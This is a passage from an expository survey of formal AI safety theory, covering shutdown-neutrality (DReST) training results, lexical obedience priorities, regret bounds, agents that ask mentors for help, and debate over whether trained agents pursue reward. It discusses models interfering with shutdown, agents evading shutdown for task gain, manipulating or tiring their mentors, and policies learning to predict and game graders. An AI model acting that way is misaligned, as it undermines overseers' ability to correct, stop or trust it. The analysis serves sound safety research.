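A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. Surprisingly, the DReST grid agents were more useful on new grids than agents with ordinary rewards, which did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice prevents overfitting.

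High scores on these measures show that the agents choose lengths at random, but not that they would leave shutdown alone, so *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tests whether the language models will give up points to influence it. In one prompt, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 60% chance of early shutdown. The model could lower that chance to 30% by losing one point in either case. A neutral agent would refuse, even though this raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5.

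After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of interfering fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which interference was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. This is encouraging, since the models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and a model that samples its answers would still interfere in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so *improved* its score at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid that kind of option. All of these tests were multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the tasks an agent would perform on a real system.

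### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad's second objection is that longer operation is often worth having. A neutral agent does its best at each length without considering that it could make a better length more likely. Someone makes a similar mistake if they reason that they would be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. If the agent can collect one coin in a short run or 1,000 in a long one, and chooses each half the time, it averages 500.5 coins and still gets the maximum score for usefulness.

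Thornley answers that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, as the taxpayer does, and POST removes any such preference between lengths. This defends the agent's consistency, but the cost to its user remains. It can be severe, as in this example:

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 (probability 0.90) | 5 (probability 0.05) | 10 (probability 0.05) |
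| Option B | 1 (probability 0.05) | 4 (probability 0.05) | 10 (probability 0.90) |

If the user cares only about the total, B stochastically dominates A, so B is better whatever the user's attitude to risk. B's expected total is 9.25, compared with 1.65 for A. The neutral agent still chooses A, because A is better given two steps and equal otherwise.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn \$1 honestly or steal \$2, and will earn a further \$100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of immediate shutdown is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly. The agent steals, for an expected total of \$3 instead of \$100. Thornley points out that the agent won't resist shutdown, so people can retrain it to dislike theft. That is an advantage over an agent that resists, provided people can undo the reckless act.

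### Giving shutdown absolute priority

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) agree that completeness is a problem, mainly because people's preferences have gaps. For shutdown, however, they propose dropping continuity.

The argument starts with an agent whose utility is the sum of two independent parts, one for the task and one for whether it shuts down. The second part always favours the same choice, whatever the human has just said. To be both useful and obedient, the agent must instead value shutdown when the human asks for it and continued operation when the human doesn't. Even then, it obeys only if the value of obeying outweighs what it would gain on the task by evading shutdown. If obeying is worth 10 and evading shutdown would add 12 to the task utility, the agent evades. If the value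 of obeying is raised to 100, the agent still evades when the gain is more than 100.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*. The agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no improvement on the task can make up for a loss of obedience. They violate continuity because the agent prefers obeying for certain and doing the task badly to a gamble with even a tiny chance of disobedience.

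An agent that ranks obedience strictly above its task won't disobey for any amount of task value, but this ranking causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Most actions slightly change the chance that the agent will obey. If it compares those chances first, it will sacrifice any amount of useful work to raise the chance of obedience from 99.99% to 99.991%, and the task will hardly ever affect its choices. Nayebi's finite weights avoid this problem, but only by assuming a limit on how valuable the task can be.

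Giving obedience lexical priority over the task also doesn't stop the agent from trying to influence which instruction it gets. If obeying "carry on" and obeying "shut down" count equally, the task breaks the tie in favour of "carry on". An agent that met the conditions of Thornley's first theorem would then try to prevent the shutdown instruction, unless the priority rule also covered attempts to influence instructions.

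## Regret, irreversible mistakes and agents that ask for help

Most of the theorems so far assume the agent has a model of its environment from the start. A learning agent has to build that model by acting, and an action it takes to gain information may do permanent harm. Results about learning agents usually concern regret, the last of the six families.

### Regret in the multi-armed bandit

The simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins, describes a learner with $K$ actions, called arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round the learner picks an arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards, which the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. If arm $a$ has mean reward $\mu(a)$, the best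 arm has mean $\mu^*$, and the learner picks arm $a_t$ in round $t$, then its regret is

$$R(T) = \mu^*\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. A doctor who gives the worse one to 300 of 1,000 patients has a regret of 300 × 0.1 = 30 cures.

The learner must try both treatments to find out which is better, but every trial of the worse one adds to its regret. The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule handles this by giving each arm a score and always picking the arm with the highest:

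$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has picked it. The square root is a margin of error: the true mean almost certainly lies within that distance of the average. With $T = 10{,}000$, an arm that has averaged 0.60 over 900 tries scores 0.74. An arm that has averaged 0.50 over 100 tries scores 0.93, so the learner picks it next. Researchers call this principle *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, because the learner treats each arm as if its true mean were at the top of its margin of error.

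A short argument shows why optimism works. Suppose every true mean lies within its margin of error. The best arm then scores at least $\mu^*$, so any arm the learner picks must also score at least $\mu^*$. But an arm's score exceeds its true mean by at most twice the margin. So if the arm's mean falls short of the best by a gap $\Delta$, then

$$\Delta \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

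Each pick of this arm costs $\Delta$, so the arm adds at most about $8\ln T/\Delta$ to the regret. This is a *logarithmic* bound.

The bound is useless when the gap is tiny, since it divides by $\Delta$. The same inequality implies that $n$ picks of an arm add at most $2\sqrt{2n\ln T}$ to the regret, whatever the gap. Adding this up over the arms gives a *square-root* bound, of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) contrasts the logarithmic bound, which describes one fixed problem as $T$ grows, with this larger bound, which describes the worst problem for a given $T$. With 10,000 rounds, a gap of about 0.01 is among the worst, because telling the arms apart takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ tries and the learner runs out of rounds first.

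The table shows how regret changes when the number of rounds rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

| Regret grows like | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 100 times as high | Unchanged |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 10 times as high | One tenth |
| $\ln T$ | 1.5 times as high | About 1/67 |

Regret is *sublinear* if the regret per round falls towards zero, as in the last two rows. Theorists usually take this to mean that the agent has learned its environment.

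### Why these bounds need recoverable mistakes

A bad choice in a bandit loses at most one round's reward, because every arm is available again in the next round, but in an MDP it can also leave the agent in a worse state. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long recovery can take with the *diameter* $D$. For each pair of states, the quickest policy for getting from one to the other has an average travel time, and the diameter is the longest of these times. An MDP with a finite diameter is called *communicating*.

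The UCRL2 algorithm extends optimism to MDPs. It picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward among those plausible given its data, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recalculates the policy whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles. In an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$, its regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

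The diameter $D$ appears in the bound because it limits how much reward an agent can lose by entering a worse state. The agent can travel from there to the better state in at most $D$ steps on average, forfeiting at most $D$ in reward, so the better state can't be worth over $D$ more. The five-state example from the start has an infinite diameter because no action leads out of off, A or B, so the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee for it.

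Unreachable states can make learning harder even when no action leads to disaster. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a family of environments with an unknown parameter $\varepsilon$. The best average reward is 1 if $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, and 1/2 if it is zero. The diameter is $1/\varepsilon$, so a learner may need a very long time to tell a tiny $\varepsilon$ from zero. Without prior knowledge, no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter might be infinite.

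Other theorists avoid the problem by resetting the agent to its starting state after each episode, or by comparing it only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that the second approach counts an agent in a trap as optimal, because it could do no better there. They also prove that an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment explores so persistently that any given event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about, provided no plan earns close to the maximum reward forever. This applies to the agent's own destruction, so with probability 1 the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

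### The trap problem

An example with two environments shows that every learner needs an assumption of this kind. In both environments, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Taking a second, untried action even once fixes all future rewards at 1 per step in the good environment and 0 per step in the bad one.

Suppose a learner takes the safe action $k$ times before it tries the other one, with $k = T$ if it never does. Until then it sees the same rewards in both environments, so $k$ can't depend on which one it is in. (If the learner chooses randomly, $k$ has the same distribution in both.)

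| | Best possible total | Learner's total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good environment | $T$ | $0.5k + (T-k)$ | $0.5k$ |
| Bad environment | $0.5T$ | $0.5k$ | $0.5(T-k)$ |

The two regrets add up to $T/2$ for every $k$, so their averages over $k$ do too. At least one must therefore be $T/4$ or more, which is 2,500 over 10,000 steps. Tossing a coin at the first step gives exactly this much regret in both environments. No agent can have sublinear regret in both, because the only informative action is also the irreversible one.

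An optimistic learner tries the untried action almost at once, since nothing it has seen rules out a reward of 1. This is sensible in a bandit, but in the bad environment it leads the agent into the trap. An agent can use prior beliefs to choose which risk to take, but if it is 90% confident of the good environment and acts on that belief, it still ends up in the trap one time in ten.

### Low regret is not safety

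Sublinear regret permits an unlimited number of mistakes, as long as they become rarer. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of survival is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the agent makes 1,000 of them in a million steps. By then its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but its chance of survival is about 0.004%.

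The total risk stays small only if the risk from each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an algorithm that achieves this with help from a mentor.

At each step $t$, their agent sees an input $x_t$, such as a patient's scan, and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The *product* of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through all $T$ steps. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, regret is the difference between two such chances:

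$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The agent should bring this *total* to zero as $T$ grows, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. It never observes a payoff, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows what they would do and, unlike the human in the off-switch game, may not know the payoff.

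The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that using the mentor's answer for a similar input $x'$ costs little:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast the risk can rise with the distance between the inputs.

### Why a mentor is not always enough

Even with these assumptions, the regret of an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps approaches 1, the maximum, in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

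The proof divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk. The other has a small risk that peaks at the midpoint and falls to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore provides no information about any other section.

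If a million steps are divided into 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, a wrong action has an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times asks nothing in at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, or on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 0.001%.

The construction works because there are far more sections than questions and far fewer sections than steps. With a million sections, local generalisation would make a wrong action so unlikely that the agent would survive about 88% of the time.

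### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The positive theorem requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy and is simple enough to learn, meaning that it has a finite *Littlestone dimension* or a finite *VC dimension*. Both measure how many different patterns of actions the class can produce. "Treat if the reading exceeds some threshold" is a class with a low VC dimension, since the threshold alone determines the policy. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be *smooth*, meaning that they don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The class in the impossibility proof doesn't meet this requirement because its complexity grows with the number of sections.

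The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class.
2. It asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. On other steps, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that policy recommends.
4. It looks for a similar earlier input on which it asked and the mentor took that same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks. Otherwise it takes the action.

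Steps 1 to 3 use a standard method called Hedge to limit the number of mistakes, and step 4 limits how bad each one can be. The agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action on a nearby input, so local generalisation guarantees that the action can't be much worse than what the mentor would do now.

For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the settings in the theorem allow about 100 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.01% if $L = 1$, so the total added risk is about 1%. (These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large.) The earlier agent with 100 mistakes survived only 37% of the time because nothing limited how much risk each mistake could add.

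The agent asks for help roughly 100,000 times, or on one step in ten. In general, for inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Irreversible environments

An agent might avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent also has to earn reward. The set of states can be infinite, some mistakes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent.

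Regret here is the difference between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned by following its own path from the same start. In the trap problem, if the mentor chooses well and the agent enters the trap, the agent's regret grows at every later step, whereas a comparison starting inside the trap would show no regret.

Their proof splits regret into two parts, one from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and one from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Suppose an algorithm keeps the total added risk of catastrophe below $\delta$ in *every* problem of the earlier kind. In one such problem, the catastrophe is any step towards worse states. The agent's chance of being somewhere worse is then at most $\delta$, so the first part of the regret is at most $\delta T$. The second part is at most $\delta$. Since $\delta$ shrinks as $T$ grows,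 the total, $\delta(T+1)$, is sublinear.

Regret and the number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out the other factors, a million steps would give these figures:

| Dimensions | Growth of regret and questions | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 3% |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 10% |
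| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 53% |
| 100 | $T^{201/202}$ | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely and eventually work alone, but a realistic agent would keep asking for help for as long as it was in use. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce how often the agent asks. They also note that the agent must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is a practical obstacle because reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

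### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Earlier designs rely on Bayesian beliefs instead of a measure of similarity. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how a human advisor behaves in it. At any step, the agent can delegate its choice to the advisor and watch what the advisor does.

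The advisor must be *$\epsilon$-sane*, meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state they take a long-run optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would be willing to take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor.

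This solves the trap problem. A sane advisor never takes the untried action in the bad environment, but takes it with probability above $\epsilon$ each time in the good one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an advisor in the good environment has less than a 1% chance of avoiding the action 44 times in a row, so an agent that sees this happen can fairly safely conclude that the action is a trap.

Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, because it approaches the best possible reward even if the advisor is right only one time in ten. As the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1, regret grows no faster than $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations no faster than $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, these powers are 1,000 and 10, and the largest possible return is 10,000. But both bounds also contain a factor of $N^{1.5}$ for $N$ hypotheses, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The regret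 bound would then exceed the largest possible return, so it would guarantee nothing at that discount rate.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world models and reverses the principle of optimism. Its agent takes models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

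In the trap problem, suppose $\beta = 0.95$ and the agent considers both environments equally likely. It has to keep both models, so the worst case is 0 for the untried action and 0.5 for the safe action, and the agent stays with the safe action. If it were 99% confident in the good environment, it would keep only that model and take the untried action.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's reward in that world would exceed the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero. Over time, the agent's expected reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and its probability of asking falls to zero.

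Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event $E$ that has not happened before. For any model of the true world, the agent's list also contains a second model that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward afterwards. No observation before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the second model never becomes less probable relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the second model, the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero, and the agent either does something else or asks for help. Designers don't need to know how to define $E$, but checking for it must not take too much computation.

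The probability of failure is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability as a fraction of $w$. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping this below 1% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. Designers could raise $w$ by having the mentor act alone for a while first. Even so, the method is intractable for any rich set of models, and its performance guarantees hold only in the limit.

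### What the mentor has to be like

The guarantees depend on the mentor in different ways:

| Design | What the mentor must do | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Nearly the mentor's chance of survival |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible MDPs | The same | Nearly the mentor's total reward |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Nearly the best possible reward |
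| Cohen and Hutter | Follow a policy on the agent's list and, for safety, avoid catastrophe | At least the mentor's reward in the limit, and probably no unprecedented events of its own |

The agents that Plaut and colleagues describe inherit their mentor's mistakes. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent is guaranteed about the same chance, and it may repeat a wrong answer in every similar case. Kosoy's agent is more sensitive to rare slips, because it treats any action the advisor might take as safe. In the bad environment, an advisor with a 0.1% chance of slipping at each delegation would have about a 4% chance of entering the trap over 44 delegations. Once a mentor has caused a harmful event, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer guarantees that their agent will avoid causing it again.

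In all these designs, the mentor takes or demonstrates an action instead of approving the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage because a person might not recognise that a complicated plan ends in disaster, but would be very unlikely to arrive at the same plan unaided.

The theorems all assume that the mentor answers within the step, and their bounds count questions but not the time needed to answer them. At one minute each, 100,000 answers would take a person about 42 forty-hour weeks. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over can't help a car that has to brake now. Where no mentor is available in time, an agent might decline to act. Plaut (2025) proves in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a cautious learner with this option can achieve sublinear regret when its inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, sublinear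 regret is again impossible. Declining must also be safe, which it isn't for a car in moving traffic.

The mentor might also be open to influence. Plaut and colleagues, like Kosoy, assume that the mentor's policy depends only on the current situation, so nothing the agent did earlier can change the answer. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor's behaviour depend on the whole history, which is more realistic and means that the agent's conduct can affect the help it gets. Their theorem offers some protection, because manipulating the mentor in an entirely new way would be an unprecedented event. It doesn't cover familiar kinds of influence. For example, an agent could wear people out without causing an unprecedented event if tiredness has already led people to make worse choices.

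## How deep reinforcement learning differs from the tabular theory

Regret bounds limit how much reward a learner loses while learning, whereas convergence theorems describe what it eventually learns. Convergence theorems are the main formal reason to expect training to produce the optimal policies that Turner and colleagues study. The best-known ones cover tabular methods, and their conditions don't hold for the neural networks that most current AI systems use.

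### What tabular convergence requires

The standard example is Q-learning, which updates its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of an action's return after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The *step size* $\alpha$, also called the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 under three conditions:

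- The learner takes every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares don't.
- Each state and action has its own entry in the table.

The proof works because discounting shrinks errors. If no estimate is wrong by more than $e$, the average target is wrong by at most $\gamma e$, because the target multiplies the next state's estimate by $\gamma$. Once the learner has updated every entry enough times, the largest error is close to $\gamma e$, and the process repeats. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 rounds. If the learner stops updating an entry, that entry keeps its error, which then affects the targets for other entries.

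Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on make each estimate the average of its targets, so random noise cancels out. If the step sizes shrink too fast, as with 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, about 58% of the initial error remains however long training lasts. If they don't shrink at all, recent noise keeps moving the estimate.

The theorem guarantees an optimal policy only in the limit, and only for the MDP in which the learner trains. Its first condition, that the learner keep trying every action in every state, is also unrealistic outside a simulator. In the five-state example, trying OFF once ends the learning unless someone returns the agent to s0. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, and concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply to real agents.

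### The policy gradient

Developers often train large networks with *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters, $P_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, and $G(\tau)$ its return. The gradient of the expected return $J$ is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau G(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

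The second step uses $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. The third holds because the probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and only the latter depend on $\theta$. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient by acting and recording what happens, without knowing the transition probabilities. Its update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G-b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

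The *baseline* $b$, often an average return, reduces noise in the updates without changing their average. With that choice of baseline, actions become more likely when the return that follows is above average and less likely when it is below.

For example, suppose an agent takes ON with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which starts at 1/2. It takes ON and gets a return of 48.6. With a baseline of 40 and $\alpha = 0.01$, $\theta$ rises by $0.01 \times 8.6 \times 0.5 = 0.043$, and the probability of ON rises to 51.1%.

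With suitable step sizes, this rule generally leads to a policy at which the gradient is zero, which need not be the best policy.

### Shared parameters, local optima and limited exploration

A network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so updating it on one state changes its output for others. This lets it handle states it has never visited, but it breaks the tabular argument that errors shrink. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and estimates a value of $w$ for one state and $2w$ for the next. All rewards are zero, so $w$ should be zero. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the first state is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$. If training mostly samples that step, $w$ grows without limit.

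Sharing parameters can also trap a policy gradient. Suppose a network can't distinguish s0 from the hub in the five-state example, and goes left with the same probability $p$ in both. Going left means ON at s0 and A at the hub, while going right means OFF and B. With reward 5 at off, 6 at A, 0 elsewhere and $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected return is

$$J(p) = 45(1-p) + 48.6\,p^2$$

This curve slopes down until $p$ reaches 0.463 and up after that. Training that starts below this point leads to an agent that always shuts down and gets 45, while training that starts above it leads to one that takes ON, then A, and gets 48.6. Always shutting down is a *local optimum*, since every small change makes it worse.

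Swapping the rewards of A and B changes the expected return to $45(1-p) + 48.6\,p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p \approx 0.037$. Wherever training starts, the trained agent then shuts down about 96% of the time, and its expected return is 45.07.

An agent that could tell the two states apart would take ON under either arrangement. Swapping the rewards of A and B never changes an optimal agent's choice between ON and OFF. The symmetry proofs require both a symmetric environment and a decision rule that treats relabelled rewards alike. This network's decision rule doesn't, because its behaviour depends on which states it confuses.

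The example also illustrates *partial observation*, where the agent's observations don't reveal its state. After the swap, always going left gets 0 and always going right gets 45, but neither of these deterministic policies is optimal. Some deterministic policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the agent can observe its state. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable, and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

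Limited exploration can keep training from reaching the optimal policy even when the network can represent it. In an example with the original rewards and separate parameters for s0 and the hub, the agent starts with a 50% chance of taking ON and, at the hub, a 10% chance of going to A. ON then returns 4.86 on average, far less than OFF, so the updates make ON rarer before the agent learns to choose A. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the chance of ON falls to about 0.003%, or one episode in 32,000, before it begins to recover. A practical training run could easily end before that recovery starts.

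(All these agents end up shutting down because OFF offers a good return that is easy to find. With other rewards, the same failures could produce an agent that stays on when shutdown is optimal.)

### Language models as decision processes

Reinforcement learning on a language model also fits the form of an MDP:

| Part of the MDP | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | All the text so far, including the prompt |
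| Action | The next token (a word or part of one) |
| Transition | The token joins the text, sometimes followed by output from a tool |
| Reward | Usually one score at the end |
| Episode | One response, or one task for a model that acts as an agent |

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that checks a maths answer or runs code against tests. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* writes the simplified objective as

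$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(y, y^*)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y^*$ the reference answer and $f$ the checker. If half the responses are correct and the baseline is 0.5, a correct response multiplies the gradient for each of its tokens by 0.5, including tokens in reasoning that didn't help.

With 100,000 possible tokens at each position, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. Training visits almost none of them, so the first convergence condition can't hold even approximately.

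The text also only gets longer during an episode, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Krakovna and Kramár count the states that an agent can keep returning to. This MDP has no such states before the episode ends, so their bound guarantees nothing. One could define the MDP over a larger world that includes persistent files and servers, but the model would observe only part of that world.

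Shutdown is seldom a state in this MDP. Every episode ends, whether the response is good or bad, and the next one starts from a new prompt. The reward depends on the text, not on whether someone later switches off the servers. Training therefore does not directly reward avoiding or accepting shutdown unless developers put such choices into the episodes, as DReST training does.

By contrast, a request to stop partway through a long task appears in the text, and a model that obeys it may lose the reward for finishing. If training includes such requests but the checker scores only the finished task, the updates favour ignoring the requests.

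### Does a trained agent want reward?

In the policy gradient, reward is a number that scales an update. Turner argues that people misread it as a description of what the trained agent wants. Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both, and thinks that deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents.

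Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations in the robot's network at those moments mostly concern rubbish, so the updates strengthen those computations. The robot might later work out that the button causes the updates. But nothing has trained it to care about the updates, and seizing the button could change its goals so that it stops putting rubbish away.

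Turner argues that training selects for high reward, but just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward during training. If the rewarded goal is also the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Nor does selecting for something always make agents aim at it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't generally aim to maximise it.

Turner applied this argument to the earlier theorem in a May 2023 note on his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions, and that the later work on retargetable agents treats them more realistically.

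The criticism affects some results more than others. The theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained agent only if its behaviour is optimal for some reward function in the count. The retargetability result needn't assume that the agent cares about reward, because it can treat reward as an input to training and the agent's behaviour as the output. But it requires training to respond to rearranged rewards in the right way, and the network that confused s0 with the hub shows how this can fail. Krakovna and Kramár also don't assume that the agent learns its training reward, though they represent whatever it learns as a reward function.

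In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that gradient descent searches for policies that get a lot of reward. He argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects will be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour the reward-predicting policy over time.

Steve Byrnes answers that an agent may start wanting to complete the task early on, while reward and task completion still coincide. If it also understands its situation, it may then avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward instead. Christiano objects that this works only if reward matches task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden adds that human feedback almost always differs slightly from task completion, so an agent can usually get slightly more reward by predicting what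 the rater will like.

Suppose a network follows a reward-predicting strategy with probability $p$ and a task-completing strategy otherwise. Because the grader makes mistakes, the first gets full reward 99% of the time and the second 95%. If one parameter sets $p$, as in the example of ON, the average gradient is $0.04\,p(1-p)$. This favours predicting reward whenever the network uses both strategies, as Christiano expects, but it is only about 0.0004 at $p = 1\%$ and zero if the network never tries predicting reward.

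Christiano's conclusion is therefore more likely to hold if training is long, grading errors are common and the model already reasons about graders. A language model can learn about graders from its initial training on text. Turner mentions such pretraining as a complication but doesn't analyse it.

Agents that plan are a clearer exception. If a program predicts the reward of each available plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, reward is its target by construction. Turner accepts this for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward. In 2023 he restricted the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of the environment. In the comments, Jacob Cannell objects to Turner's picture of an agent that avoids a reward because it predicts how the resulting update would change the agent itself. Cannell argues that such an agent already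 has a predictive model, which it could use to pursue reward.

### Instrumental reasoning over the course of training

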